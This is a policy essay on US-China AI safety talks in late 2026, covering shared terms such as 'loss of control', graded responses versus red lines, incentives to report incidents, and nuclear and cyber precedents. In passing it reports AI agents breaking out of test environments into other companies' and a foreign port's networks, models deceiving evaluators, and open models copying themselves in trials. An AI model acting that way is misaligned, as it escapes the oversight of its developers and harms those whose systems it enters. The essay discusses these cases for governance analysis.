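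Some proposals concern prevention. In his New York speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Either would be useful, but the Hugging Face case shows a gap in both. The agents in that case did their damage during an exercise, so tests before release have to be safe themselves. China's filing rules would not have helped, because they cover only services offered to the public.

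### Shenzhen and the missing exchange

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, joined by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The United States had not yet published its own account. The reported results do not include the channel's staffing or a definition of "incident".

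Trump's public statements that week are hard to reconcile. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good". On 20 November, back at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", explaining that the technology "may be too super". KJZZ notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails.

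The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies. A deal between "the two of us", as he put it, would leave out the United Nations. China might accept such a deal, but it would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's insistence that the UN is the main channel for AI governance. Yuyuan Tantian's list for November ends with a call to let more countries be heard.

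It is not clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Before the summit, VOA expected it around or during the APEC meeting. United Daily News later reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate meeting for 27 November, and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants in person and online. No official source is known to have confirmed that date. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin still described the exchange as due that month, so it evidently did not count the summit as the exchange. If the meeting went ahead, it is not known who attended. Bessent and He led the first exchange, and preparations for the second were still under the trade mechanism, so they would be the obvious people to lead it.

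Both sides may still be interested in the AI channel even if it starts slowly. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which began work only in late September. Its agriculture group first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Officials thus took six months to start regular talks on farm goods, a subject they know well. The AI channel was only two months old at the time. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could announce there how the channel will work, though neither government seems to have published plans for AI at the summit.

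### Can the talks survive the chip dispute?

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Chinese companies barred from buying the most advanced American AI chips could still use them in data centres abroad, a loophole that the new measures are meant to close, according to CNA. After the summit Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips", and then that he would accept no sales at all, but Washington still licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors.

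Bessent argued in New York that the two countries could compete and still cooperate on risk. He said they needed the will to recognise "where common purpose must prevail over competing interests". Events that month partly support him. The new restrictions did not stop the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI at the height of the dispute, and the agriculture group met a week later.

But the talks are poorly protected from the dispute, because many of the same people handle both. Bloomberg reports that Bessent's and Rubio's departments helped draft the new chip restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry, which announced the first AI dialogue in September, threatened countermeasures against the restrictions. China has also broken off safety talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

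Rivalry also limits what the two sides can discuss. A useful incident report would describe what the model could do and how it got out, which a competitor would like to know. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan believes Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If both are right, Trump would have less room to approve them if China narrowed the gap.

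Others worry that the United States will give up too much. Frankel, in *Speak Loudly, Carry a Small Stick*, argues that Trump puts national security second whenever a deal seems possible. Frankel's latest example is Nvidia. Its board reinstated its chief executive on 23 November at Trump's demand, while American officials were investigating whether an Nvidia customer had routed restricted chips to China. If chip controls are negotiable, China has a reason to raise them in the AI talks, as it did in Geneva, even though Bessent kept them out in September.

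The next deadlines all concern trade. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the two sides do not renew it, the tariff on most Chinese goods would apparently rise to 40 percent under a plan the Trump administration has announced, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). Bessent and He would have to deal with the trade dispute while their governments were still deciding what an AI incident is.

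## Can shared words support common norms between rivals?

China and the United States now describe some AI risks in similar words. Xi wants AI "under human control". In November 2026 Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The case for thinking that such words can support a common norm rests on four premises:

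1. The shared terms pick out the same cases.
2. They let each side say what would break the norm.
3. Both sides keep an interest in complying while they compete.
4. Each side can notice when the other breaks the norm.

A term that fails one of these tests may still help diplomats start a conversation, but neither government could rely on it in a crisis.

### Do the terms pick out the same cases?

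The table sorts four cases by how Chinese and American officials and experts would probably describe them.

| Case | Chinese usage | American usage | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's agent enters a Chinese port's network by accident | Loss of control (*shikong*), or "boundary-crossing" | Loss of control | Mostly |
| A terrorist uses an open-weight model to make a weapon | Loss of control over weapons knowledge | Misuse | On the harm, but not on the term |
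| A chatbot criticises the Party | A threat to political security | Ordinary speech | No |
| An officer approves a mission once, and drones then choose their own targets | Human control, if someone can suspend the drones | Human involvement | Yes, because both terms are loose |

AI agents are the most promising case for common norms. Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, reported on OpenAI's agents in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), whose headline refers to frequent "loss-of-control incidents". In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng Youde (2026) more cautiously called the Hugging Face break-in boundary-crossing (越界行为) and argued that isolated cases under test conditions don't prove that AI is wholly out of control. English-speaking researchers could accept both descriptions, since they also distinguish partial from complete loss of control.

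TC260's language has also moved closer to English usage. Version 3.0 of its Framework lists models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments, according to *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. The Hangzhou agent would fit this list well, though it fitted the most vivid passage of version 2.0 poorly.

A Chinese official might still not accept that the port break-in was an accident. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats to China's cybersecurity, according to Infobae's Spanish-language New York Times article, *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

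In the weapon case, the Chinese term also covers the responsibility of whoever let the dangerous knowledge out, while "misuse" covers only the terrorist's. If a terrorist used a Chinese open model, American negotiators might gain more by using China's term than their own.

The two usages lead to opposite judgments of the chatbot. Chen warned that hostile use of AI could threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security", as quoted in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The White House treats a model's agreement with the Party as a defect. But the two governments have some common ground on deepfakes. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times that Chinese officials fear a deepfake of Xi making an announcement he never made. Washington would presumably object to a forged speech by an American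 president, so the two sides could discuss forged statements by leaders without settling what a chatbot may say about the Party.

The shared wording is almost useless for the drones. China's 2022 paper would allow drones that a person could suspend and that distinguished soldiers from civilians. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a single approval might satisfy. Both governments could say that a person was in charge without ruling out anything they wanted to do.

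One objection is that the words matter less than the worry behind them. Lin Ching-fu, a Taiwanese law professor, told Lianhe Zaobao in *既要防失控又不愿落后* (2026) that different systems translate the same uncertainty into different policy languages. States have also cooperated without agreeing on a definition. The United Nations has never agreed on a general definition of terrorism, but its members have adopted separate treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and bombings. This is a good reason to list particular acts instead of arguing about what "loss of control" means. It isn't a reason to rely on the broad terms, because the terrorism treaties work by avoiding the disputed word.

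### What would break the norm?

A useful norm would let Beijing or Washington name an act and say that it crossed a limit both had accepted. The phrase "keep AI under human control" does not specify what would count as a government's failure to do so.

Liu Chong has proposed a way for rivals to reach common norms. He directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal on 30 September 2026, five days after Xi's Washington visit ended, and Choi Heon-gyu (최헌규) of the South Korean agency Newspim summarised the report.

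Liu wants the dialogue to begin with a common understanding of new AI risks and build trust from there. Governments, companies and researchers would share a set of risk terms and criteria, which would answer questions such as these:

- How much autonomous behaviour makes a system dangerous?
- Which actions by a model count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow down or stop training?

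He proposes a response that becomes stronger as the risk grows, rather than fixed red lines, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. The two countries would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would have to hand over core technology or model parameters.

For example, if an agent tried and failed to leave a test network, the laboratory might only have to keep a record. If the agent reached another company's server, the laboratory would tell its own government. If it crossed a border, that government would call the other government. If it copied itself and engineers could not stop it, training would halt. Liu's questions call for a scale like this, though Choi's summary does not include one.

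Experience with red lines supports him. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines, which Siddiqui and colleagues note included autonomous replication and deception of regulators. That December, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, respectively. Critics could reply that copying itself in a laboratory is far from escaping the laboratory, but the red line did not make that distinction. No developer is known to have withdrawn a model because of the result.

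Under graded responses, however, a government could try to avoid a duty by arguing that an incident belonged one level lower. A simple red line is easier for the public to understand and harder to reinterpret. It is probably best to use grades for most events and keep a few red lines for the worst, such as an AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons. Li Yan, who heads another CICIR institute, wrote in HK01's *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善* (2026) that multilateral rules could draw "red lines" for the intensity of competition. Her position is compatible with Liu's, since she was writing about conduct between states and Liu was writing mainly about what models do.

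Liu's proposal also serves Chinese interests. He says American companies should lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. He also says mature safety tools should become public goods, which would help countries that have fewer of them. CICIR's ties to the security ministry make his article a useful signal of what Beijing may discuss, but it is not a government offer.

Other experts in China have pointed to the same gap. In ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026), Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing said that China and the United States must first sort out which problems are safety risks, which are matters for regulating research, and which incidents they should report promptly. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua wants "clear conditions for when contact should be initiated" in a crisis, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation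 on AI risks* (2026). Huw Roberts, an Oxford researcher, told Lianhe Zaobao that agreeing on what counts as loss of control would be a more important step than a hotline.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, also recommends establishing a way to define urgent safety concerns. The demand for definitions is therefore not just a Chinese tactic, although the two governments may want different definitions.

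### Why keep a promise to a rival?

One objection from sceptics is that a government gives up nothing by saying it wants AI under human control. Economists call such messages "cheap talk", and the standard result is that they are believable only as far as the sender's and receiver's interests overlap.

The other charge is that China's talk of AI safety is tactical. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing views AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" and will never trade political security for an international agreement. Chinese writers make a similar charge against Americans. An essay from CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua, argues that talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley companies look like essential partners in controlling the danger. The essay also acknowledges that China's phrase "global public good" challenges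 Western dominance.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay gave Chinese sceptics better evidence. He called for slower AI development and safety talks with China, but also for tighter chip controls to widen the American lead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lianhe Zaobao that such measures can have legitimate security grounds, but become competition policy if they are judged by whether they delay China's progress.

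A self-interested government may still keep a promise if it expects to deal with the same rival again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained how this can happen without trust. Applied to reporting AI incidents, a simple version of the reasoning says that a government should report if

q × b × d/(1 − d) ≥ g

Here g is what one side gains by hiding an incident, b is what a working channel is worth to that side each year, q is the chance that the other side discovers the concealment and ends the arrangement, and d is how much the first side values next year compared with this one.

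Suppose a government gains 1 from hiding an incident and 0.5 a year from keeping the channel. If it values next year at 90 percent of this year, it should report the incident whenever the chance of discovery is above about 22 percent. If it expects relations to collapse and values next year at only half of this year, it should hide the incident even if discovery is certain. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a trade truce that expires in January 2027 matters to an AI channel that has nothing to do with tariffs.

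The interest in complying also varies by case. Both countries lose if AI agents stray into each other's ports and power grids. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, names cybersecurity as one of two large-scale dangers that have received special attention in China. Agreement on open weights is harder because Chinese companies compete through open models, so a limit on releasing them would hurt China more than the United States. Both armies want speed in drones, and the two countries have no shared interest to protect on chatbots.

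Agreeing to slow down AI development is likely to be harder than agreeing to report incidents. Chan writes that Chinese companies, short of computing power, think rapid AI self-improvement is still far off, and would rather catch up. Qi Haotian of Peking University argues more generally in *超越二元论* (2025) that when two countries disagree about how serious a risk is, they differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which makes friction more likely. A norm against racing ahead would face this problem.

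Many analysts therefore have more modest goals for dialogue. Chris McGuire, who doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September results, told a panel that dialogue could still serve as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose *Foreign Policy* article CISS translated into Chinese, says that dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can keep it from leading to a crisis. This view of the near future is more convincing because it is consistent with most of what the sceptics say about motives and requires only that each side learn something about what the other fears.

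### Who would notice a breach?

Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects cooperation to remain voluntary. According to Huxiu's summary of an interview with him, checking compliance is difficult and touches on each country's technological sovereignty, so cooperation will probably take the form of notices about misuse and abnormal incidents, along with exchanges between scientists.

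Some breaches would be easier to notice than others. An agent in someone else's network leaves traces there, and the victim may find them before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and test whether it gives instructions for building a weapon. Beijing can't examine closed American models as thoroughly as outsiders can examine the open models that worry Washington.

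Training inside a laboratory is much harder to observe. Amodei has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each American laboratory with continuing access to training. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms but that current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role. Even if both countries had such evaluators, each country would have to rely on the other's reports. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that both sides should accept independent verification, with rules based on what a model can do rather than where it was developed, but neither government has offered to do this.

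A norm may not need perfect inspection, because the formula above requires only a reasonable chance of discovery. Whistleblowers, hacked companies and security researchers raise that chance enough for a norm against computer break-ins to work. But the chance may be too low to influence an army that keeps its own records of drone strikes.

### How words gain force

Scholars of international norms have described several ways in which words can change what states do even when they signed for selfish reasons.

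Amitav Acharya's 2004 theory of *localisation* explains why foreign ideas often change when they spread. Local leaders keep the parts that fit existing beliefs, drop others, and connect what they keep to something familiar. His main example was Southeast Asia, whose governments adopted the European idea of security through regular dialogue but rejected intervention in each other's affairs. CnAISDA developed in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment study of its origins describes Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who built a body that could talk to foreign institutes while fitting China's domestic politics.

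Localisation gives an idea local supporters, which helps it to last. But the parts that local leaders drop may be the ones other governments care about most. The Chinese companies' safety commitments, for example, kept the commitment to testing but dropped the duty to stop at a threshold. Acharya would not call that a failure to adopt the norm, though an American negotiator might.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a *norm life cycle* in 1998. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. After a tipping point, which rarely comes before a third of states have joined, others follow quickly because they want to look respectable. For example, the ban on anti-personnel landmines had about 60 supporters by May 1997, and more than 120 countries signed the treaty that December. In the last stage, officials follow the norm with little thought.

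The text endorsed at New Delhi was much weaker than the Bletchley Declaration, so its nearly ninety supporters are little evidence that a norm against dangerous AI has spread, even though that number alone would seem to put AI safety past the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that some states matter more than others. A landmine ban could make progress without China and the United States because many other countries used mines, but a norm on frontier AI would need both countries because they build most of the systems it would cover.

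Some signs suggest the norm is taking hold in China. On 16 November 2026 the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. It is still better evidence than a diplomatic text, because *Qiushi* is written for party officials.

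Frank Schimmelfennig's idea of *rhetorical entrapment* is the most relevant to rivals who quote each other's words against each other. Some European Union members expected to lose money from eastern enlargement but agreed to it anyway. Schimmelfennig argued in 2001 that they did so because they had promised for decades to welcome any European democracy, and could not openly refuse without discrediting themselves. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of their promise.

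Foreign campaigners already collect official statements that they can use as such reminders. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that fears superintelligence, quotes Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Beijing could use Bessent's sentence about human judgment in the same way. But entrapment worked in Europe because the members belonged to one community and cared what the others thought of their principles. Accusations of hypocrisy between China and the United States are routine and easy to ignore.

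Holding officials to their leaders' words may work better inside China than between rival governments. A ministry official can't openly reject Xi's wording, so a regulator who wants tests for loss of control can present them as carrying out his instructions. A rival who wanted more content filters could cite the same wording, because "control" covers both. Foreign governments could help the regulator who wants the tests by quoting Chinese passages about AI systems that nobody can stop.

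*Useful ambiguity* leaves disagreements unresolved. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it, without saying whether it agreed. The wording let the two countries build relations while they continued to disagree. In September 2026, the two sides did the same on a small scale when each used its own name for AI.

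Ambiguity is useful when the alternative is no talks and nobody has to act on the disputed word soon. But an official who receives a report of foreign agents in a power grid has to act soon. The two governments can therefore be vague about why they are talking and what to call the technology, but they need to be precise about which events should prompt a phone call.

### Two precedents

China has previously led an effort to agree on shared terms for nuclear issues. It headed a working group on terminology set up by the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2015 the five published a *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* with 227 entries. Many definitions followed existing treaties and documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The glossary included little on the ideas the five disagreed about most, such as what makes a nuclear balance stable.

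The nuclear glossary gave diplomats and interpreters a common reference, and China went on to lead work on further terms, but it did not produce restraint. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. Neither development violated the glossary, because it defined terms without committing states to anything.

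Experts have started similar work on AI. CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to a CISS collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Governments could build on those reports, but the nuclear case suggests they would be tempted to define the easy terms and leave out the ones Liu asks about.

The United States and China made a cyber commitment in September 2015 with hardly any shared vocabulary. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline on cybercrime. Washington had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, so Beijing had an immediate reason to agree. Two months later, the G20 endorsed a similar rule.

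The two countries disagreed then, as they do now, about what "security" on the internet means. The commitment avoided that dispute by covering only theft for commercial advantage, such as stealing a turbine design for a competitor. It did not cover ordinary espionage, such as spying on a ministry.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups it linked to China. However, the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American indictments of Chinese officers and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may explain more of the fall than the agreement does. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding.

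In November 2018, during the trade war, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in many countries in association with the Ministry of State Security, to which CICIR is tied. China denied the accusations. The promise gave Washington a specific standard to cite, but citing it did not restore compliance once relations had deteriorated.

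Of the four AI cases, the agent in a foreign network most resembles the theft of trade secrets. Officials can describe the act without agreeing on a theory of AI safety, and victims and private security companies have a fair chance of noticing it. A norm against it would also have an advantage over the 2015 commitment, because a government gains little when a company's agent accidentally breaks into a foreign port, whereas stolen designs were worth a great deal to the companies that received them.
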